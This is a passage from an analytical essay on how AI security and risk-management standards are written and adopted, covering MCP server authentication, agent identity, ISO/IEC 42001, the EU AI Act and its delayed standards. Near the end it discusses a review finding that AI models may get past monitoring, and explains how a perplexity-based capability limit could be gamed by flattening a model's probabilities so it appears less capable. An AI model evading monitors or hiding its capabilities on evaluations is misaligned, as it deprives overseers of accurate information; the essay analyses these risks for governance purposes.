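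A simpler explanation for much of the lag is that the protocol was new. The first version of MCP did not require a login for remote servers, because its designers mainly had local use in mind, where the server runs on the user's own computer. A March 2025 revision added OAuth, and revisions in June and November changed the details. Even then, the specification described how a remote server should handle a login but did not require one. A developer who built a server in early 2025 and never updated it could be out of date without having decided to save money at users' expense.

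Padilla puts more weight on defaults that MCP inherited from local use. The quickest setup produces a server without a login, which is reasonable on a laptop but risky on the internet. Two popular database programs, Elasticsearch and Redis, once had the same problem. This explanation doesn't require server operators to have bad incentives, but it leaves open why the kits' developers chose those defaults. Requiring a login would make MCP harder to try, and being easy to try is part of why it spread.

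If youth is the main cause, the share of open servers should fall as developers replace old ones. The two studies' samples differ too much to show whether this is happening, so someone would have to repeat the same scan after a year or so. Time alone may not be enough, because OAuth is hard to get right. Zhou and colleagues cite a 2022 study of 100 OAuth providers unrelated to MCP, in which 97 left at least one known threat unaddressed.

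Some servers are also open on purpose, since a server that offers weather forecasts or public documentation doesn't need a login. When Zhou and colleagues checked a random selection of open servers, most were tests or demonstrations with no apparent sensitive data, though the paper doesn't give the number checked. The 40.55 percent is therefore an upper limit on the share of servers that wrongly lack a login, and the true share could be much lower.

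Padilla's repeated scans also suggest that many servers were experiments. Of the 464 servers found on July 21, 193 (41.6 percent) had disappeared three days later. But the riskiest servers tended to stay online, perhaps because people were using them for real work. Of the 41 servers Padilla rated critical, the most dangerous grade, only nine (22 percent) had disappeared.

Padilla counted 687 tools that required no login and could run commands on the server's own machine. If a stranger uses such a tool, the server's operator is usually the first to suffer, so operators who leave these servers open probably haven't thought about the danger or have misjudged it.

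Suppose adding a login costs an operator $500 and prevents a 1 percent chance of a breach. If the breach would cost the operator $20,000 and its users $60,000, the login saves the operator only $200 on average, so the operator will skip it, even though it would save the operator and its users $800 in total. As with DNSSEC, the operator would choose differently if it had to pay for its users' losses. But if the breach would cost the operator $100,000, the login saves the operator $1,000 on average. An operator that still skips it is making a mistake, and a warning or a safer default would probably help more than a fine.

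To tell these cases apart, researchers could compare servers that hold other people's accounts with similar servers that endanger only their operators. If the first group were much less secure, that would be good evidence of an externality. Neither study made this comparison. Until someone does, MCP supports only the conclusion that a compatibility standard can spread across an industry within a year without bringing good security with it.

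### Work on agent identity

Standards bodies are now trying to close the gap. *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization* (Booth, Fisher and colleagues, February 2026) proposed a NIST project on how organisations can apply existing identity standards to agents. An agent would have its own identity, so a company's systems could distinguish it from a person. Its permissions would be limited and linked to the user who delegated the task, and a log would connect each action to the agent that took it. The paper drew more than 600 formal responses, according to Identiverse's description of *Advancing Standards for Agent Identity*, a talk by one of the paper's writers.

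The project will start with agents inside companies and leave agents from untrusted outside sources for later. This is practical because a company can control both the agent and the systems it uses. Incentives are also least likely to be the problem there, since the company that pays for the security gets much of the benefit. A2A is designed to make it easy for agents to work across organisations, where they are harder to govern.

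NIST's August 2026 post *Back to the Future* observes that early users of agents are putting features and quick results ahead of security. Many people give an agent their own password, so nobody can tell afterwards whether the person or the agent acted. The post argues that most of the standards needed to avoid this already exist, at least for companies. It says that for consumers the "secure path" also has to be the "easy path", and that work on credentials that tie an agent to its user is still at an early stage.

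Other groups are working on parts of the same problem. The Coalition for Secure AI published an industry guide, *Agentic Identity and Access Management* (2026), in March, and the OpenID Foundation (2026), which maintains a widely used login standard, has a group on identity for AI. *W3C, IETF, and the Emerging Shape of AI Standards* (Flanagan, 2026) finds less direct duplication than expected between two of the main internet standards bodies, although the number of committees might suggest a repeat of the contest between OSI and TCP/IP.

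NIST itself has so far mostly issued advice. In September, NIST (2026) finalised guidelines on protecting access tokens from misuse. In November, NCCoE's project was still collecting comments, according to its web page, *Software and SI Agent Identity and Authorization* ("SI" stands for super intelligence, the term the page now uses for AI). This material is useful to companies that already want to secure their agents, but it does little to persuade developers who don't want to add a login.

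The maintainers of the software kits could probably do more. Padilla wants them to make OAuth the default for remote servers, so that developers would have to turn the login off deliberately. A few maintainers could then change the behaviour of thousands of developers, much as hosting companies did by switching on IPv6 for their customers. Padilla also wants directories of MCP servers to show whether each one requires a login. The companies behind the popular assistants could also warn users about open servers, as Chrome did with unencrypted websites. Such a warning would be harder to design, because almost any website can use encryption without inconveniencing its visitors, while a login on a public weather server would be a nuisance. A scanner can easily detect whether a server has a login, but Zhou and colleagues needed a good deal of manual work to find that all 119 of the logins they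 tested were flawed.

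## How AI risk management standards are being written and adopted

A company following an AI risk management standard has to think carefully about whom its AI system might harm, which is much harder for outsiders to check than whether a login works. Two of the best-known standards, ISO/IEC 42001 and the NIST AI Risk Management Framework, are voluntary. European standards bodies are writing another set to support the EU's AI Act but are well behind schedule.

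### One clause of ISO/IEC 42001

ISO and the IEC published ISO/IEC 42001 in December 2023. It has the same structure as the ISO standards for quality and environmental management. A company sets a policy, gives managers responsibility for it, plans for risks, trains its staff, reviews its performance and corrects problems. An annex lists 38 controls, such as recording where training data came from, and the company must justify leaving any out. Outside auditors can then certify that the company meets the standard.

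Clause 6.1.4 deals most directly with people outside the company. It requires the company to have a process for assessing how an AI system could affect individuals, groups and society through intended use or foreseeable misuse. The company must document the findings and consider them in its wider risk assessment.

Suppose the maker of a hiring tool follows this clause. It lists job applicants among the people affected, runs test applications through the tool, and finds that the tool shortlists 20 percent of the men and 15 percent of equally qualified women, a ratio of 0.75. The company compares this ratio with a criterion it chose itself. If it chose to accept anything above 0.7, it can stop there. If it chose 0.8, it has to respond, for example by retraining the model or warning customers, and a manager has to approve whatever risk remains. Either way, the company has the documents an auditor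 will want to see.

Under the clause, the company must also consider the jurisdictions where it deploys the system, so a country's discrimination law may rule out the laxer threshold. But the standard contains no figure of its own, so the same text can serve a hospital supplier and a games studio, and two certified companies can tolerate quite different amounts of bias.

NIST's framework, published in January 2023, covers similar topics under four headings. For the hiring tool, "govern" means deciding who is accountable for it, and "map" means identifying who uses it and whom it affects. "Measure" includes testing for bias and recording the results, and "manage" includes deciding whether to release the tool. NIST lets each organization using the framework decide how much risk is acceptable, and it doesn't certify anyone.

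### Who adopts the voluntary standards

Early holders of ISO/IEC 42001 certificates include companies that sell AI to other businesses. Amazon's cloud division announced its first certificate, which covered only four named services, in November 2024, and Anthropic announced one in January 2025. This fits the argument that business customers give suppliers a reason to certify, but press releases are weak evidence of motive because few companies would say publicly that they certified to win contracts.

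Some American states have given companies another reason to adopt these standards by offering a legal defence. A Colorado AI law, passed in 2024 and later postponed, gave companies a defence if they followed NIST's framework or ISO/IEC 42001 and corrected their violations. Under a 2025 Texas law, a company that discovers a violation through its own internal review has a defence if it substantially complies with NIST's guidance on generative AI. Like the negligence defence that Mueller and Yoo describe, these defences let companies use their compliance with a voluntary document in court, but they could reward mere paperwork.

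The number of certificates would give a rough idea of how far ISO/IEC 42001 has spread. NIST's framework has no certificates, so estimates of how many companies use it depend on what companies report. A company can sincerely say it uses the framework even if it has only copied the four headings into a presentation.

### Europe's late standards

The AI Act puts broad duties on the providers of AI it classes as high-risk, including hiring tools. For example, a system must have an appropriate level of accuracy, and people must be able to oversee it. The harmonised standards are supposed to supply the detail. The European Commission asked CEN and CENELEC to write them in May 2023, when the Act was still a proposal. The Commission's *General FAQ* lists the ten areas the request covers, including risk management, data quality and cybersecurity.

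CEN and CENELEC could have saved time by adopting ISO/IEC 42001, as their agreements with the international bodies allow. But the European Commission judged the standard unsuitable for Article 17 of the AI Act, which requires a quality management system. In a February 2026 reply to the European Ombudsman, the Commission said that the standard and the Act differed fundamentally in their concepts of risk and in the objectives of their management systems.

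ISO and the AI Act both use the word "risk" but define it differently. ISO defines it as the effect, good or bad, of uncertainty on a company's own objectives. The AI Act defines it as the combination of the probability of harm and the severity of that harm. A company that follows ISO/IEC 42001 must consider harm to applicants, but it has a lot of freedom to decide how much that harm weighs against its commercial goals. Under the Act's definition, a company cannot offset an applicant's loss against its own gain.

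So the committee had to write a new standard, and the work went slowly. The European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline last updated in October 2026, records that CEN and CENELEC missed the original deadline of April 2025. The Commission revised its request that June and extended the deadline to August, but CEN and CENELEC missed that deadline too.

In October 2025 CEN and CENELEC relaxed their rules for AI standards. A European standard normally goes through an enquiry, in which national members and others comment on the draft, and then a formal vote. According to CEN-CENELEC's *Update on CEN and CENELEC’s Decision to Accelerate the Development of Standards* (2025), an AI standard could now skip the vote if the enquiry went well, and the committee would deal with any comments in the next version. CEN and CENELEC called the measure exceptional and temporary. It speeds up publication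 but requires less agreement, so a company may have to work with a first version whose faults commenters have already pointed out.

The first standard to come out of this process was EN 18286, on quality management. CEN-CENELEC's *First Standard Approved under the AI Act* dates its approval to June 2026, and CEN-CENELEC's *EN 18286 in the Spotlight* (2026) announced its publication at the end of July. The Official Journal cited it on October 14, 2026, according to Digital Policy Alert's *CEN-CENELEC standard on quality management system for EU AI Act regulatory purposes*. Accounts that give October as the month of publication probably mean this citation. Because of the citation, a company that follows EN 18286 is now presumed to comply with the parts of the Act the standard covers. The other requested standards, including the one on risk management, were still unfinished in late October.

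By then, the EU had postponed the duties themselves. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), adopted on July 8, moved the main obligations for hiring tools and similar uses from August 2026 to December 2, 2027. Those for AI in regulated products such as medical devices now start on August 2, 2028. The regulation's preamble cites both the late standards and the late appointment of national authorities as reasons for the delay, so we can't attribute all of it to the committee.

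An exemption for older systems extends the effect of the postponement beyond the new dates. A provider that lawfully puts a high-risk system on the market before the rules apply to it can keep selling the same model without meeting the new requirements, as long as the design stays the same. A hiring tool launched in November 2027 could therefore be exempt from rules that would apply to an identical one launched two months later. Most AI products change often, so the exemption may not last long, but it still gives developers a reason to launch early and avoid updates that regulators would consider significant.

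The arrangement also weakens the incentive to finish the standard. If legal duties don't apply until a standard is ready, a company that doesn't want those duties benefits from delay. The Commission hasn't accused anyone of stalling, and many companies would rather know the rules. But a company that stalled a telecom committee would usually delay its own sales too.

### A code in place of a standard

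The AI Act's separate rules for general-purpose models, such as those behind ChatGPT and Claude, have applied since August 2025. As of October 2026, the Commission had not requested any harmonised standards for these models. It relies instead on a voluntary Code of Practice, which 13 independent experts drafted with comments from more than a thousand participants. The Code, published in July 2025, has chapters on transparency, copyright, and safety and security. The safety and security chapter applies only to the most capable models, which the Act treats as posing a "systemic risk".

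Much of the safety chapter concerns how a company organises its work. One measure requires a developer to divide responsibility for risk into four parts, which the European Commission's *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (2026) lists as oversight, ownership, support and monitoring, and assurance. Roughly, a board committee might oversee the whole process, a named manager would be responsible for the risk that a model helps someone make a weapon, a risk team would support that manager and monitor the risk, and auditors would check that the arrangement works. The company must also give these people enough staff, money, information and computing power.

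The Commission's report on this measure came out more than a year after the code, so developers that signed in 2025 had to work out for themselves how independent their auditors should be, and they may have reached different answers. The report interprets the text as lawyers interpret statutes and turns it into a detailed checklist, because this measure was judged to need the most clarification.

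A company that signs the code can point to it to show that it complies with the Act, but gets no presumption of conformity.

Most leading developers signed anyway, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. xAI accepted only the chapter on safety and security, and Meta refused to sign, complaining of legal uncertainty and measures that went beyond the Act. So a presumption of conformity isn't necessary to get companies to join. But all of these companies have to obey the Act whether they sign or not, and since August 2026 the Commission has been able to fine them for violations. We can therefore infer little from the signatures about how many companies would have accepted the same code without a law behind it.

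### What slowed the European standards

MCP became the industry's usual choice about a year after its release, while EN 18286 took more than three years to appear. MCP's year excludes the time Anthropic spent writing the specification, whereas the European standard's three years were spent entirely on writing. The difference therefore can't simply be attributed to the network effect that MCP has and a quality management standard lacks. It is more useful to compare how long several non-binding and legally backed documents took to write.

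| Document | Work began | Published | Time taken | Who settled the text |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NIST AI Risk Management Framework | July 2021 | January 2023 | 18 months | A US agency |
| Code of Practice for general-purpose AI | September 2024 | July 2025 | 9 months | 13 appointed experts |
| EN 18286 | May 2023 | July 2026 | 38 months | European standards bodies |
| First standard for the Cyber Resilience Act | February 2025 | November 2026 | 21 months | European standards bodies |

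The Cyber Resilience Act is an EU law on the security of products with digital elements. The first European standard supporting it was published on November 18, 2026, according to the European Commission's *First European standard published to support the Cyber Resilience Act*. The standard is a useful comparison for AI standards because its drafters also had to fit their text to an EU law, but on a subject with a longer technical tradition.

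The first AI standard and the first cybersecurity standard each took 24 months from the publication of the relevant law, in July 2024 for AI and November 2024 for cybersecurity. Counted from the request to the committee, AI took nearly twice as long, but the AI committee received its request before the EU had settled the law. This suggests that much of the delay had little to do with AI, though two cases can't establish it. They also cover only the first standard under each law, which may have been the easiest to write.

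Fitting a standard to a law takes time because every requirement has to support a particular legal duty. In February 2025, about a dozen Commission officials reviewed all the draft AI standards against a checklist. They found problems with the level of technical detail, the scope and structure of the standards, and how they fitted together. Anthropic didn't need this kind of approval before releasing MCP.

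The rules for reaching consensus probably slowed the work as well. The Code of Practice covers the same law and some of the most disputed questions in AI, yet its drafters finished in nine months. They listened to a thousand people but didn't need national delegations to agree on the wording. Their task was also easier because the code creates no presumption of conformity, so they could leave a phrase vague and let the Commission explain it later, as it did with the four responsibilities.

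Disagreements about values are harder to settle quickly. Engineers can argue for months about the format of an MCP message, but most of them will accept any format that works. People who disagree about how much bias a hiring tool may have won't accept a threshold just because everyone uses it. A standards committee can avoid the argument by telling each company to choose its own threshold, as ISO/IEC 42001 does, but that leaves regulators very little to enforce.

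Measurement causes further trouble. Under the Commission's checklist, a test should be reproducible and the text should leave no room for arbitrary choices. A laboratory can meet that for a radio signal, but a language model's results may change with the wording of the prompt or the latest update. It is perhaps no accident that the first finished standard describes how a company should organise itself, while those on accuracy and robustness are still to come. (The same checklist prefers requirements on the product to requirements on the company. A quality management standard can hardly satisfy that, but Article 17 asks for one.)

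The network effect may still play some part. MCP's early users put up with its weak login rules because it was useful to them straight away and they could expect improvements. Few companies would be as patient with an unfinished safety standard that cost them money from the first day. But we can't use the year and the 38 months to measure how large this effect is.

### A dispute over strictness

Companies fought over 5G standards in large part to earn patent royalties. A company that gets its preferred wording into an AI risk management standard can gain a lighter duty, or one that it already meets and its rivals don't, but it can't charge those rivals for assessing their risks. So the arguments are mostly about how strict the requirements are and who has to meet them.

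The rejection of ISO/IEC 42001 and the postponement of the AI Act both involved arguments of this kind. Certified companies would have liked their certificates to count under Article 17, but the Commission decided that the standard required the wrong thing. The regulation that postponed the AI Act also softened companies' duty to ensure that their staff understand AI. Companies now need only take measures to support that understanding. One stated reason was the burden on smaller firms.

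In the United States, the dispute is more openly about values. The Trump administration's AI Action Plan of July 2025 recommended that NIST remove references to misinformation, climate change, and diversity, equity and inclusion from its framework. That edit would change which harms companies using the framework have to consider, but it wouldn't favor any company's technology.

Some participants have products to sell. A firm that audits or tests AI systems gains customers if a standard requires outside checks. BSI's *EN 18286 and EU AI Act webinar* (2026) finds that neither of the older management standards, ISO 9001 and ISO/IEC 42001, provides the compliance strategy that Article 17 requires. This agrees with the Commission's judgement, but BSI sells standards and certification, and the finding gives companies that already hold both certificates a reason to buy more.

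### Who sits on the committee

If the dispute is over how strict the standards should be, it matters who writes them. Two counts of the members of JTC 21, the committee that writes the European AI standards, seem to contradict each other. Corporate Europe Observatory, which campaigns against corporate lobbying, examined 143 members. *Big Tech’s influence on EU AI standards raises concerns* reports the group's finding that 55 percent represented companies or consultancies, 16 percent came from academia and 9 percent represented civil society. The Commission cites a March 2025 questionnaire in which civil society, public authorities, academics and "independents" made up more than half of the experts.

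Both counts could be right. On a committee of 100 people, for example, 40 might work for companies, 20 might be self-employed consultants, and 40 might come from universities, governments and campaign groups. Companies have a 60 percent majority if the consultants are grouped with them, but only 40 percent of the seats if the consultants are considered independent. To choose between the counts, we would need to know who pays the consultants, which Corporate Europe Observatory wants the Commission to make them disclose.

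Even with full disclosure, some people would be hard to classify, because people in this field often have several jobs. *Making digital regulation work* (Kilian, Jäck and Ebel, 2025) examines the difficulties that providers face with the AI Act's standards. Robert Kilian sits on the board of the German AI industry's association, runs a company that tests AI systems, and teaches at a university in Berlin. A survey that allowed only one affiliation per person could put him under industry, auditing or academia.

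The number of participants also doesn't show how much time each person can give. The EU funds four organisations to represent small businesses, consumers, the environment and workers in standards work, and all four follow JTC 21. The trade unions' organisation receives an average of about €366,000 a year for this work, which has to cover every subject from machinery to AI. A large technology company can easily pay several people to work on AI standards alone. But the small businesses' organisation leads the working group drafting the risk management and quality management standards, which gives it more influence than its number of participants alone would. Small firms may not want the same thing as consumers, since strict duties cost small firms proportionately more.

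The Commission defends industry's large role by arguing that translating law into specifications takes technical expertise and that companies are the main users of the resulting standards. This defence is reasonable when a standard's users also suffer if it is bad. It is weaker for a standard on hiring tools, because job applicants have the most to lose and will never read it.

Outsiders can't easily judge how the balance works in practice, because the meetings are confidential. When participants use what they heard in a meeting, the committee's code of conduct forbids them to reveal who else took part or whom those people work for, unless the person consents or the information is in the official minutes, which the public can't see. Corporate Europe Observatory complained to the European Ombudsman, the EU's watchdog for maladministration, who opened an inquiry in September 2025.

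In 2024 the EU's Court of Justice ruled that the public has an overriding interest in access to harmonised standards that form part of EU law. The Commission accepts this, but argues that a standard becomes part of EU law only when the Official Journal cites it. On that view, drafts and minutes can stay private. The Commission also says that releasing them would harm the commercial interests of CEN and CENELEC, which own and sell the texts. The Official Journal cited EN 18286 in October, so by the Commission's reasoning the public now has a right to read the standard, but not to know who asked for a requirement to be removed.

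In an April 2026 letter, *Meeting concerning how the European Commission ensures transparency, inclusiveness and accountability*, European Ombudsman Teresa Anjinho pointed out that the court had not decided whether the public interest extends to minutes and lists of participants, and asked whether the Commission had legal means to demand more openness. On November 27 she went further and asked the Commission to address the matter with the organisations writing the standards (European Ombudsman, *Commission asked to enhance transparency around development of EU standards for AI*, 2026).

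Experts may compromise more readily in private meetings, where their employers and the press aren't watching. But secrecy does more damage here than it would with a compatibility standard. Users will find out about a bad connector when it breaks, but if a committee quietly drops a test for bias, the finished standard will look complete to anyone who didn't see the earlier draft.

### Checking whether a risk report is right

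For most of the uses that the AI Act lists as high-risk, companies will check for themselves whether they follow the standards. The maker of a hiring tool, for example, will assess its own product and sign a declaration, although the authorities can investigate later. Among the listed uses, only biometric systems, such as those that recognise faces, currently require assessment by an outside body, and even their providers can avoid it if they follow the harmonised standards in full.

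An outside review may not be conclusive either. In October 2026, METR, a research group that evaluates AI models, published *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. Anthropic had concluded that, as of July 2026, its models posed a low risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment, which means pursuing aims their developer didn't intend.

METR's best guess was that this was correct, but it attributed the low risk mainly to the limits of what the models could do, more than to Anthropic's safeguards or training. The distinction matters because a safeguard that works may keep working for the next model, while the weaknesses that kept the last model harmless may disappear as models become more capable. METR called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment".

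METR reviewed one company's argument and did not audit it against a standard. If a standard had required Anthropic to assess the risk, write down its reasoning and let an outsider comment, Anthropic would have passed. An auditor who checked only for these steps would have missed almost everything METR found.

METR also saw examples that Anthropic had left out of the public version, and these led it to think that Anthropic's monitoring was weaker than the published evidence suggested. Customers and others who had only the public report would have come away too optimistic. Withholding such material can be justified, because a detailed account of how models get past monitoring might help someone evade it. But it means that only reviewers with privileged access can check the report, and the company can usually decide who gets that access.

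The most troubling part of the review is that METR wasn't confident its methods would have detected a higher risk if there had been one. This makes a favourable review much less reassuring than it seems. To take an invented example, suppose we think there is a 20 percent chance that a company's models are dangerous, and a reviewer approves 95 percent of safe companies but also 60 percent of dangerous ones. After an approval, the chance of danger falls only to about 14 percent. If the reviewer approved just 10 percent of dangerous companies, it would fall to about 3 percent. Nobody knows the real numbers, and without them we can't say how much reassurance a certificate should give.

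Researchers who disagreed about whether a model was misaligned would have no agreed instrument to settle the question, whereas a second team can repeat a soot measurement, as in the Gujarat experiment.

### A number instead of a judgement

A standard could avoid this problem by using something simpler to measure. In November 2026, OpenAI's Sam Altman and Greg Brockman proposed that AI companies agree on limits to how far their systems may exceed human ability. According to The Next Web's *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*, the limits would change over time, and a company would have to show that it had adequate safeguards before passing each one. These limits resemble the threshold in Fudenberg and Koh's model of two competing firms, but the firms in the model know exactly how far they are from it.

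Real companies would need a yardstick, and OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, suggested perplexity, which measures how well a model predicts text. A tester gives the model a passage and records the probability it assigned to each word that actually came next. For N words with probabilities p₁ to p_N,

perplexity = exp(−(ln p₁ + … + ln p_N) / N).

If the model gives every correct word a probability of 50 percent, its perplexity is 2, as if it were choosing between two equally likely words each time. At 25 percent, its perplexity is 4. Lower perplexity means better prediction, and models that predict text better have generally been more capable at other things too. The test costs little to run and doesn't require judging a company's motives or paperwork, so it avoids most of the difficulties METR ran into.

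Jared Kaplan of Anthropic replied on December 4 in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*. He published Anthropic's figures and offered to work with OpenAI on the problem, but argued that perplexity misses much of what makes models capable and is easy to game.

A company could make its model appear less capable on a perplexity test by flattening the model's probabilities beforehand. If the model gave the correct next word a probability of 50 percent and ranked it first, flattening could lower that probability to 25 percent while keeping the word in first place. The perplexity would rise from 2 to 4, but a user who always received the top-ranked word would get the same answers as before. An inspector who could examine the model's inner workings might catch this, but the inspection would make the test slower and more expensive.

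Part of the problem is that a limit reverses the usual incentive. Companies normally want high scores on ability tests, so testers have learned to watch for cheating that makes a model look more capable than it is. Under a limit, a company would want its model to look less capable, and hiding an ability is much easier than faking one.

Kaplan's other objection applies even to honest companies. He argued that a limit on perplexity would push developers towards more reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding it for completing tasks. This can make a model much better at writing software or carrying out long plans without making it any better at predicting ordinary text. A company that had reached the limit could therefore keep making its models more powerful without breaking the rules.

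A broader set of tests would be harder to get around, but the companies would have to agree on which abilities to include and how much each should count. That would restart their argument about strictness, since every company would know which tests its own models were about to reach.
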